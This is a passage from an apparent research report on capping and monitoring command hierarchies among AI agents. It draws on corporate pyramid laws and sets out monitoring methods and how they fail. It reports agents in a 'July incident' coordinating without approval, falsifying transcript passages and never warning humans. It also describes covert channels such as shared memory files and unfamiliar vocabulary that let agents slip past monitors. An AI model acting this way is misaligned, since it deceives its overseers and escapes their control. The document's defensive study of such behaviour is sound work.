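A limit on AI hierarchy must specify which humans count as levels. If none do, an agent could ask an employee to forward its instructions to another agent, and the link between the two agents would not be counted. If every human counts, an agent in a firm with five levels of management exceeds a depth cap of 2 before it does anything. One solution is to start counting at the first agent below the responsible human, and to treat a human who only forwards an agent's instructions as part of the channel between agents.

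The last choice is when to count advice as command. In the bottom-up schemes that Diaconescu and colleagues describe, higher levels only recommend, but if every agent always follows the recommendations, they have the same effect as orders. However, a rule that counts all influential information as command would also count prices, which Diaconescu and colleagues give as an example of a signal that guides people but leaves them free to decide. They add that systems built separately may have incompatible schemes of authority, so one agent could treat another's suggestion as an order. The sender's intention is therefore a poor test of command. A better test is whether the recipient follows the advice even when it conflicts with an instruction from its approved superior.

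### The American limit on layers

Legislators had to make several of the same choices in company law, although it is only an analogy because companies control each other through votes, whereas agents direct each other through messages. In the United States, 40 large holding companies (companies that exist mainly to control others) produced 89% of the country's electric power in 1931. Pérez-González (2014) notes in *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance* that some utilities had more than ten layers of companies above them. Whoever controlled the top of such a pyramid needed only a small investment to direct the utilities at the bottom, and could overcharge them for services.

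The U.S. Congress responded with the *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*. A company counted as a holding company if it held at least 10% of the votes in a utility or in another holding company. Because an owner could stop at 9.9%, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could also designate anyone it found, after a hearing, to have a "controlling influence", including people who acted together under an informal understanding. A company at or above 10% was presumed to have control, but it could apply to the SEC to show that it had none.

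The limit on layers allowed a holding company H to control a second holding company S, which could control a utility U. But H had to give up S if S controlled a third holding company that stood between S and the utility. If each arrow represents one company's direct control of another, the maximum depth was 2. The SEC also had to deal with any company that "unduly or unnecessarily" complicated the group's structure, so a group could meet the numerical limit and still break the law.

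Congress let the SEC exempt groups that operated mainly in one state, companies that were only incidentally in the utility business, and companies that held shares temporarily, for instance to recover a debt. The SEC could refuse an exemption that would harm the public, investors or consumers.

Utility groups fought the Act in court, and the SEC did not begin formal proceedings against the largest ones until 1940. In August 1942 the SEC ordered two middle-layer companies, American Power & Light and Electric Power & Light, to dissolve, and they appealed, according to Magruder (1944) in *American Power & L. Co. v. Securities and Ex. Com'n*. The U.S. Supreme Court later found no serious doubt that Congress had the power to eliminate such structures. The groups had almost fully complied by 1952, 17 years after the Act.

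The limit eventually flattened the industry. In Pérez-González's data, the share of utilities with more than two layers of owners fell from 64% in 1935 to 2.3% in 1955. Utilities that became independent were more productive, more profitable and lost less energy. These results come from a preliminary draft. The performance results compare independent utilities with members of groups, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from removing layers.

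Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues found in *The Great Pyramids of America* (2013) that the Act had no effect on pyramids in other industries, which were the majority. They link the flattening of those groups partly to a tax that the government charged, from 1935, each time a dividend passed from a subsidiary to its parent. At a rate of 10%, for example, a dividend that passed up three levels would lose 27% of its value. Companies could avoid the tax by owning more than 85% of a subsidiary, and many raised their stakes.

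A designer could copy this approach by deducting part of a group's computing budget for each additional step of delegation. Unlike a cap, this would allow an extra layer when its benefit outweighed the lost computing. It would do little to stop a group with a large budget from adding layers, and groups would aim to qualify for any exemption, just as the 85% threshold became a target.

### India and Israel

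India's *Companies (Restriction on number of layers) Rules, 2017* allow a company at most two layers of subsidiaries. Under the Companies Act, a company is a subsidiary if another company controls its board or holds a majority stake in it. The government wanted to stop people from using layers of shell companies to divert money, evade tax or launder funds, according to TaxGuru, an Indian tax website. Banks, other finance companies, insurers and government companies are exempt. An Indian company may acquire a foreign company with more than two layers if the foreign country's law allows them.

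The limit also exempts one layer of wholly owned subsidiaries, but this exception proved hard to interpret because it was unclear which company had to own them. Mondaq's *restriction on the number of layers of subsidiaries* gives the example of a company that owns part of B1, which owns all of B2. The top company indirectly owns only part of B2, so B2's layer may not qualify. A rule for agents that exempted "fully supervised" helpers would raise the same question about who had to supervise them.

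The penalties were small. BloombergQuint's *Companies Can Now Have Only Two Layers Of Subsidiaries* (2017) reports a fine of up to 10,000 rupees (about $150 at the time), plus up to 1,000 rupees a day if the breach continued. Companies that already had more layers had to disclose them within 150 days.

Israel's limit, adopted in 2013, is stricter. Botosh (2020), in *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law*, a review for Israel's parliament, reports that 24 business groups controlled 136 of the 596 companies on the stock exchange in 2010. One group had seven layers. The law gave groups until December 2017 to reduce their pyramids to three layers and until December 2019 to reduce them to two, counting the parent as a layer. Only companies that have sold shares or bonds to the public count toward the limit. A group may have three layers if its top company has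 no controlling shareholder, as IFLR's *Developments in the Israeli corporate law* explains.

"Two layers" therefore has a different meaning in each country:

| Law | Chain that it allows | Depth in arrows | Depth with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1935 | Holding company, second holding company, utility | 2 | No fixed limit for exempt groups |
| India, 2017 | Parent and two layers of subsidiaries | 2 | 3, if one layer is wholly owned |
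| Israel, 2013 | Public parent and public subsidiary | 1 | 2, if nobody controls the parent |

Israel does not count private companies as layers, so a group could remove a layer by taking a company off the stock exchange. Globes' *Concentration Law will result in many TASE delistings* predicted many such exits, and Botosh reports that the companies that left had been worth about 31 billion shekels. A deal also removed a layer at the top of the IDB group. According to XBMA, which follows mergers and acquisitions, this turned four third-layer companies into second-layer ones, although they had not moved within the group.

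Botosh cites a study by Israel's securities regulator that found 68 companies had removed a layer by the end of 2018. Only 11 (16%) gave the law as the reason, while 31 cited financial difficulties and 20 cited business strategy. Seven others had added a third layer over the same period. The OECD's *Case study on Israel* credits reforms with dramatically reducing the size and dominance of company groups, but these figures suggest that many pyramids would have shrunk anyway.

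The most instructive dispute was over whether a company, Property and Building, still controlled another, Gav-Yam, after cutting its stake to 34.9%. Property and Building announced that it did not. Two campaign groups objected that it did, because its stake was much larger than anyone else's and the head of its business group controlled Gav-Yam's board. The Ministry of Justice was still reviewing the case in early 2020. The same problem would arise if an agent stopped giving orders but everyone still obeyed it.

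### Where the comparison breaks down

Agents can reorganise in minutes, while companies take months or years. Under the American Act, an order declaring that one company controlled another could not take effect for at least 30 days. A company that had to change its structure then had a year, or sometimes two, to comply. The July group formed within hours and did most of its work in less than a week.

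Appeals are also harder to allow for AI agents than for companies. An American company that applied for an exemption in good faith was exempt until the SEC decided. If agents had the same right, a group could finish its work before anyone ruled on its structure.

Regulators can measure control of a company by counting votes, but one AI agent's influence over another's decisions has no equivalent of a 10% stake. Fines make little sense for an agent without property, so a penalty has to affect its owner or its permissions.

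However, software has one advantage over company law, because a program that delivers messages between agents can reject an assignment before anyone acts on it, whereas regulators had to take apart structures that already existed.

### Why one number can't suit every task

A depth of 2 is enough for 26 agents if one directs five and each of the five directs four. In a group of 500 limited to the same depth, at least one agent would have to direct 22 others. If no agent could direct more than five others, the group would need a depth of 4. According to Aulin's law, groups of weaker agents may need more layers.

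The depth of a hierarchy also has little to do with how much harm it could cause. Four layers of agents that sort public photographs are less dangerous than two agents that can change hospital records.

None of the three countries relied on one number for all companies. Israel's law also restricts very large groups from receiving licences for essential services, but it contains no clear measure of their power. According to Botosh, the responsible committee published its own criteria in 2019, including how essential a group's services were and how much influence it had over regulators. In one case, the committee recommended giving a group more licences to generate electricity only if it sold its media holdings. A rule for agents could make a similar trade by allowing more layers of hierarchy in a group of agents that has no access to the internet.

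### A rule for 26 agents

The following specification is an illustration for one job. Orchestrator A directs five sub-agents, each of which directs four helpers:

```
A
├── B: B1  B2  B3  B4
├── C: C1  C2  C3  C4
├── D: D1  D2  D3  D4
├── E: E1  E2  E3  E4
└── F: F1  F2  F3  F4
```

Each of the 26 agents could in principle assign work to any of the other 25, which makes 650 possible links. A responsible human approves only the 25 links on the chart.

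| Part of the rule | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Group | The 26 agents, plus any other agent that gives a task to a member or accepts one |
| Assignment | One agent gives another a task that requires new work, through any channel, and the other starts it |
| Approved links | A to the five sub-agents, and each sub-agent to its own four helpers |
| Depth | At most 2, starting from A |
| Period | The whole job, with a new count whenever a human changes the chart; links expire after 24 hours unless a human renews them |
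| Copies | Each running copy is a separate agent; a replacement may take over a position only after its predecessor has stopped, and the handover is not an assignment |
| Humans | The responsible human is not a layer; an instruction that an agent sends through a human counts as the agent's own |
| Exceptions | Reports, warnings and answers from existing knowledge; any agent may also ask another to pause a dangerous action for ten minutes while a human decides |
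| Breach | The software blocks the assignment and informs the human; if work has begun, the recipient stops it; a third breach pauses the whole group until a human has reviewed it |

The particular times and the number of breaches are arbitrary, and nobody has tested the rule.

The depth cap is there to restrict later changes to the chart, since the approved links already have a depth of 2. If helper B1 asks for permission to direct B2, a busy human might agree without noticing that this creates a third level. With the cap, the human also has to raise the limit before B1 can direct B2.

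Restarting the count after each change to the chart prevents promotions from inflating the measured depth. Suppose sub-agent B fails and a human puts B1 in charge of the team. A record of the whole job would contain a chain from A to B to B1 to B2, with a depth of 3, although the depth never exceeded 2 at any one time. Agents can't exploit the restart, because only a human can change the chart.

### An answer to a question

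Suppose B1 asks C1 which version of a database the project uses, and C1 answers from its notes. This is allowed because C1 did no new work. A rule that treated every question as an assignment would create too many messages to check. In July, questions and requests outnumbered coordination messages by about five to one, so including them would have meant checking about six times as many messages.

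It is a breach if B1 asks C1 to run 40 tests and C1 starts on them. The request should go from B1 up to B and A, then down through C to C1, which takes four messages instead of one. If such requests are common, the human can approve a link from B to C1, which keeps the depth at 2. A link from B1 to C1 would raise the depth to 3.

The boundary between existing knowledge and new work will sometimes be unclear. Looking up one line in a file is trivial compared with reading 300 pages. The rule could include a limit, such as one search per answer.

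### A helper whose advice everyone follows

Suppose D3 is so good at finding faults that all 25 other agents follow its advice. The rule as written allows this, because D3 hasn't assigned anything. If giving advice that others follow counted as command, D3 would have a span of 25, and the group would break the rule by following its best-informed member's advice. Barkett's experiment suggests that such cases will be common, since the weaker model usually deferred to the stronger one, whatever its own title.

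Allowing the advice is also risky, because one mistake by D3 could mislead the whole group. The rule could therefore include the test of conflicting instructions. If C tells C2 to repair a fault in one way, and C2 follows D3's different advice without asking C, the advice would count as an assignment from D3, which is an unapproved link.

The test still fails if C always does what D3 suggests, since C's instructions will then never conflict with D3's advice. A partial remedy, found in the American Act, is to treat a number as a reason for review instead of as proof of control. For example, a human could review the group if more than half of its changes of plan followed one agent's advice. The human might find that D3 was simply right, or might ask another agent for a second opinion before important decisions.

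### Orders in a shared file

E4 sends no messages, but it writes in a shared file that B2, C3 and F1 should each rewrite part of a program. They read the file and do so. An instruction given through any channel counts as an assignment, so the group now has three unapproved links. The chain from A to E to E4 to B2 also exceeds the depth cap.

An entry that names nobody is harder to judge. Diaconescu and colleagues describe "blackboard" systems, in which agents contribute to a public store of knowledge and each uses it to adjust its own behaviour. The statement that 40 tests remain is useful knowledge, while "run test 12 next" is closer to an order. But E4 could write the first statement knowing that other agents would respond by running the tests.

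It is easier to control who can write in each file than to judge what the writer meant. Each team could have its own task list that only its sub-agent could add to, and the whole group could share a separate file for facts. If B3 took a task from C's list, it would be accepting work from C over an unapproved link. The drawback is that an idle helper couldn't take work from another team without a change to the chart.

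### Approved links and numerical ceilings

A purely numerical ceiling might allow this group 26 agents, a depth of 2 and a span of 5. E4's orders would exceed it because they add a third level, but sub-agent B could give work to C1 without exceeding it, since the depth would still be 2 and B would direct only five agents.

The ceiling could also miss a complete change of leadership. Suppose B starts to direct A, C, D, E and F, and A takes over B's four helpers. A, the orchestrator the human chose, is now a subordinate, but the group still has 26 agents, a depth of 2 and a largest span of 5. The links form the same pattern as before, so every measure that depends only on that pattern gives the same score. Under the approved-link rule, nine of the 25 links are breaches, five from B and four from A.

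The number of such rearrangements is enormous. There are 26! ways to place 26 agents in 26 positions. Many of these are equivalent, because swapping two helpers on one team, or two whole teams, leaves everyone with the same superior. The number of different hierarchies with this shape is therefore

26! / (5! × (4!)⁵) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁷

The numerical ceiling allows all of them. The approved-link rule allows one.

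The July incident shows the same weakness. The project to find out how the scoring worked had a depth of 2, so a cap of 2 would have permitted it. But OpenAI had approved no links between the agents, so the first accepted assignment would have broken an approved-link rule, though someone would still have had to detect it.

A numerical ceiling lets a group reorganise when an agent fails or the task changes, without waiting for a human. A regulator can also apply one ceiling to thousands of groups, but can't draw a chart for each. Without a ceiling, a human with poor judgement could approve a star in which one agent directs 25 others, or a chain of command with a depth of 25.

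The two kinds of rule therefore work best together, with a ceiling on the charts that humans may approve and a list of approved links that the agents must keep to. This combination suits a group with one owner, but when agents from different companies hire each other, there may be no human with authority to approve a chart for all of them. A strict approved-link rule would then forbid every assignment between companies, including ordinary contracts. Each company could approve the links its own agents make or accept, but no company would see the whole chain, so they would have to share records to limit its total depth.

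## How could a limit on hierarchy be monitored?

A list of approved links, like the one for the group of 26 agents, is useful only if someone can find out which links the agents use. A monitor, which could be a program, a person or both, can do this in six steps. It records which agents start which others, collects the agents' messages, decides which messages are assignments that another agent accepted, draws a command graph for a set period, compares the graph with the approved links, and reports any breach to a human. Each step has a typical error, and errors in earlier steps carry over into later ones.

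### Recording starts and collecting messages

The easiest step is to record when an agent starts a sub-agent, because the software that runs the agents can log every such request. Orders between existing agents appear only in their messages, so this log does not show the whole hierarchy, though it is often mistaken for a complete record.

A monitor that collects messages is most likely to miss a channel that nobody thinks of as a means of communication. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave groups of four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, so neither could finish it without the other's result. The instructions described the store as an aid to the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents.

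In one version of the experiment, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version, built independently by another researcher, both were right in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store instead of a shared one, they never succeeded in either version. The agents were therefore communicating through the shared store, even though nobody had told them that they shared it.

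A harmless-looking instruction could affect whether agents read each other's notes. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 50 of 50 runs with the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", and in 1 of 50 without it. The model also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read each other's notes in all 40 valid runs of the original experiment, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in only 2 of 50. A group that has never used a shared store to coordinate may therefore start after a small change to its instructions or its model. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating the stores of different agents and logging any shared state.

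The investigators of the July incident had unusually good data, but it was still missing some of the agents' communication. OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through the same internal system. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. To check their transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search for the author of each. The agent found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another 6. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered nearly all the agents involved but only slightly over 90% of those agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts had gaps.

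Gaps in a log are more likely to hide part of a long chain of command than part of a short one. If a log misses one assignment in ten at random, it records both assignments in a two-step chain 81% of the time (0.9²), but all the assignments in a four-step chain only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A monitor with incomplete logs will miss some of the deepest hierarchies unless agents repeat their assignments often enough to fill the gaps.

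### Which messages are accepted assignments?

A monitor that searches for the wrong words can miss nearly all the communication between agents. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the public logs of the German wiki that OpenAI agents had used as a message board. A first search for words such as "message", "reply" and "contact" found communication in 33 of 13,692 revisions. Murtuza then read some of the posts and saw that the agents used other words, such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer". A new search using this vocabulary found 4,320. Murtuza checked a sample of 132 of these, and all contained at least one strong sign of communication. The sample included only posts the search had found, so it can't show how many the search missed.

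Giving each message only one label causes a similar problem. In Murtuza's first analysis, the program put most revisions in a broad category before trying the narrower ones, and four kinds of behaviour got a count of zero. A monitor that works this way might label "Could you run these 40 tests?" as a question and never count it as an assignment. Murtuza fixed this by testing for each kind of behaviour separately, so that one message can have several labels.

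A search that is too broad will mislabel other messages as assignments. The July board had about 63,000 messages that were not files, and Wijk and colleagues classed about 3,800 of them as coordination. If a classifier wrongly marked 1% of the rest as assignments, it would add about 600 false assignments.

The monitor also has to establish that the recipient accepted the assignment. The typical error is to assume that an agent that read a message also acted on it. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs, two agents with unrelated tasks saved their results under the same name by chance. One of them read the other's number, 77, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. The log recorded this contact, though it had no effect. Agents running on GPT-5 nano read another agent's entry in 45 of 49 runs, but the pair with the shared calculation both got the right answer in only 15.

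A monitor has to judge whether an agent accepted an assignment by what the agent did next. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model rate the most important messages each agent read, on a scale of 1 to 5, by how much the agent changed its actions in response. A monitor could count an assignment as accepted if it scored above some rating, but it would then depend on the model's judgement of what the agent would have done without the message.

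### Drawing the graph and comparing it with the approved links

To draw a graph for one day or one job, a monitor has to know who sent each assignment and when. The July transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could put an assignment in the wrong day's graph or make an order seem to come before the one that caused it.

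Inconsistent names cause errors that are harder to notice. One of the wiki's files put a prefix on page names and another left it off, so Murtuza's program at first matched none of 5,217 deletions to their pages. After the names were corrected, it matched 3,969. If a monitor's records list one agent under two names, an approved link can look like a breach, and a coordinator with ten subordinates can look like two coordinators with five each.

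Murtuza had also removed agents with few posts before looking for links between events, which hid the short-lived agents that the analysis was supposed to find. In a command graph, the same filter would remove any agent that accepted one order and then stopped running, as some volunteers did in July. The monitor should build the full graph first and exclude agents with few records only from statistics that need many observations.

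A computer can easily compare the finished graph with the list of approved links. The likely error is using a list from the wrong time. If a human approves a link at noon, a monitor that checks the whole day against the evening's list will miss any unapproved use of that link in the morning. Each approval therefore needs a start time and an end time.

### Coordination without commands

The comparison works only if agents give orders that a monitor can recognise. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination in a game where agents exchanged no messages. Each of ten agents proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others proposed or how many others there are. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back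 and forth past the target, so they need to react differently.

Riedl's tests use *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. One test calculates

S = I(V now; V next) − sum over all agents k of I(X_k now; V next)

V is the group's error (its total minus the target), and X_k is agent k's number compared with an equal share of the target. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do.

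In a simpler game, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and V records whether they match. They match in every odd round and differ in every even round, but each agent's own choices look like coin tosses. The current V predicts the next V perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information, and each agent's choice alone gives 0 bits, so S is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Now suppose ten agents copy a leader's choice in every round, the leader alternates between 0 and 1, and V is the choice they all make. V again predicts its next value perfectly, but each agent's choice predicts it equally well, so this perfectly obedient group gets a very low score: S is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Riedl acknowledges that duplicated information can make the score negative even in a coordinated group, and also uses two other tests. One measures what a pair of agents jointly reveals about its own next move, and the other measures how well three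 agents together predict the group's next error.

Riedl compared the scores with scores from data shuffled in two ways. One shuffle mixes up which agent proposed which number. The other shifts each agent's numbers in time, which keeps the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others.

The main experiment ran 600 groups on GPT-4.1, 200 in each of three conditions. Agents received only the rules in the first condition, the rules and an invented personality in the second, and both of these plus an instruction to think about what other agents might do in the third. The pooled results showed coordination in every condition, but three agents together predicted the group's next error better than chance only in the third. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, so a monitor that checked only success rates would have missed this difference.

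The test is much weaker for a single group. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant result at the usual 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce. The pooled result probably came from small effects in the same direction across many groups. A researcher can detect such a pattern by pooling 600 groups, but this doesn't help a monitor responsible for only one. Riedl also studied only one game, and the score doesn't identify a leader.

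*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests of this kind before claiming that a group is more than the sum of its parts. Such tests can also give badly misleading results. Murtuza tested whether different agents tended to edit the same wiki page within 24 hours of each other by comparing the real logs with copies in which the agents' names were shuffled. The first version of the test discarded every pair of edits by a single agent before the comparison. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents, so no shuffle could produce a higher count, and the result looked like strong evidence of coordination.

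In the corrected test, 88.55% of the pairs came from two different agents. This was significantly lower than chance would predict, because agents often made several edits in a row to the same page. Yet the wiki's posts contain thousands of messages in which agents passed information to each other. A statistical test of timing can therefore miss coordination that is obvious from the messages.

*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a monitor that also examines activity inside the models, and tests it on simulated auctions with colluding bidders. On average, the probability that the monitor scored a randomly chosen case of collusion higher than a randomly chosen honest case was 0.993 when all the bidders ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. An unplanned group whose members belong to several companies would probably be harder to monitor, because its models may differ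 and there may be no single monitor with access to all of them.

### How many transcripts must a monitor read?

If statistics can't settle the matter, someone has to read what the agents did. Suppose a hidden coordinator directs a share q of a large group, and the monitor reads n transcripts chosen at random. The probability that none of them belongs to an agent under the coordinator is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such agent, the monitor needs

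1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

| Share of agents under the coordinator | Transcripts needed | Transcripts needed if the reader recognises only half of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |

If 2% of the agents in a group are under a hidden coordinator, a monitor that reads 29 transcripts has only a 44% chance of seeing one of them. Finding none in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the group has no hidden coordinator.

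The sample also has to be random. The first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues came from a search for signs of intrusion and contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The later set came from a broader search for any contact with the message board. A monitor that reads only suspicious transcripts may find breaches sooner, but it can't use them to estimate how common breaches are.

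Reading transcripts is expensive because they can be very long. Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, 149 transcripts would cost about $46,000, although running a single check on each should cost less than the many separate analyses they ran.

Once the monitor has found a coordinator, it needs far more data to measure the coordinator's reach. The range of 17% to 48% given earlier for the busiest July coordinator, whose assignments had reached 9 of 30 sampled agents, comes from the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion:

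[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.3, n is 30, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the rule had limited each coordinator's reach to a third of the group, this sample could not have shown whether the agent exceeded it. A sample four times as large with the same proportion would still give a range of about 23% to 39%.

### Falsified records and unreliable readers

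These calculations assume that the transcripts are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If the rate were the same elsewhere, a random sample of 29 would have an 88% chance of including at least one such transcript. The known falsifications were all small and easy to spot, so they probably did little to distort the account of who directed whom. But the investigators' search missed some cases, and they could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier, more general search for deception had found none of the falsified passages.

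Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check. These agents were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an action it described was malicious and deceptive.

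Some of the attackers ran on this same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because a model that readily cooperates with other agents may also judge them leniently. The investigators were also short of time, and they believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

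One way to measure a reader's reliability is to add invented breaches to copies of the records and count how many it finds. Testing it on ordinary records that humans have already checked would show how often it raises a false alarm. We need both rates to judge how likely an alarm is to indicate a real breach.

### When most alarms are false

The last step is to pass breaches to a human, and the typical error is to send so many false alarms that the human stops taking them seriously. Suppose 1 group in 1,000 is in breach, and a detector catches 90% of breaches but also raises an alarm for 1% of the groups that follow the rule. With 100,000 groups, the results would be:

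| | In breach | Not in breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms (about 8%) are correct. If every alarm automatically paused the group it flagged, the monitor would pause about 11 groups that were within the limit for each one in breach.

Catching more breaches would barely change this. If a detector caught all 100, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the original detector's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise its share of correct alarms to 47%. Watching groups that are more likely to break the rule would also help. If 1 group in 10 were in breach, 91% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

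Humans can't count on the agents to report the real cases. Unlike the objectors in the DeepMind swarm, none of the July agents is known to have warned a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered doing so.

A second detector could check each alarm before it reaches a human. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, 81 real breaches and about 10 false alarms would remain, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be correct. If both detectors ran on the same model and misread the same messages, the second would remove far fewer of the false alarms.
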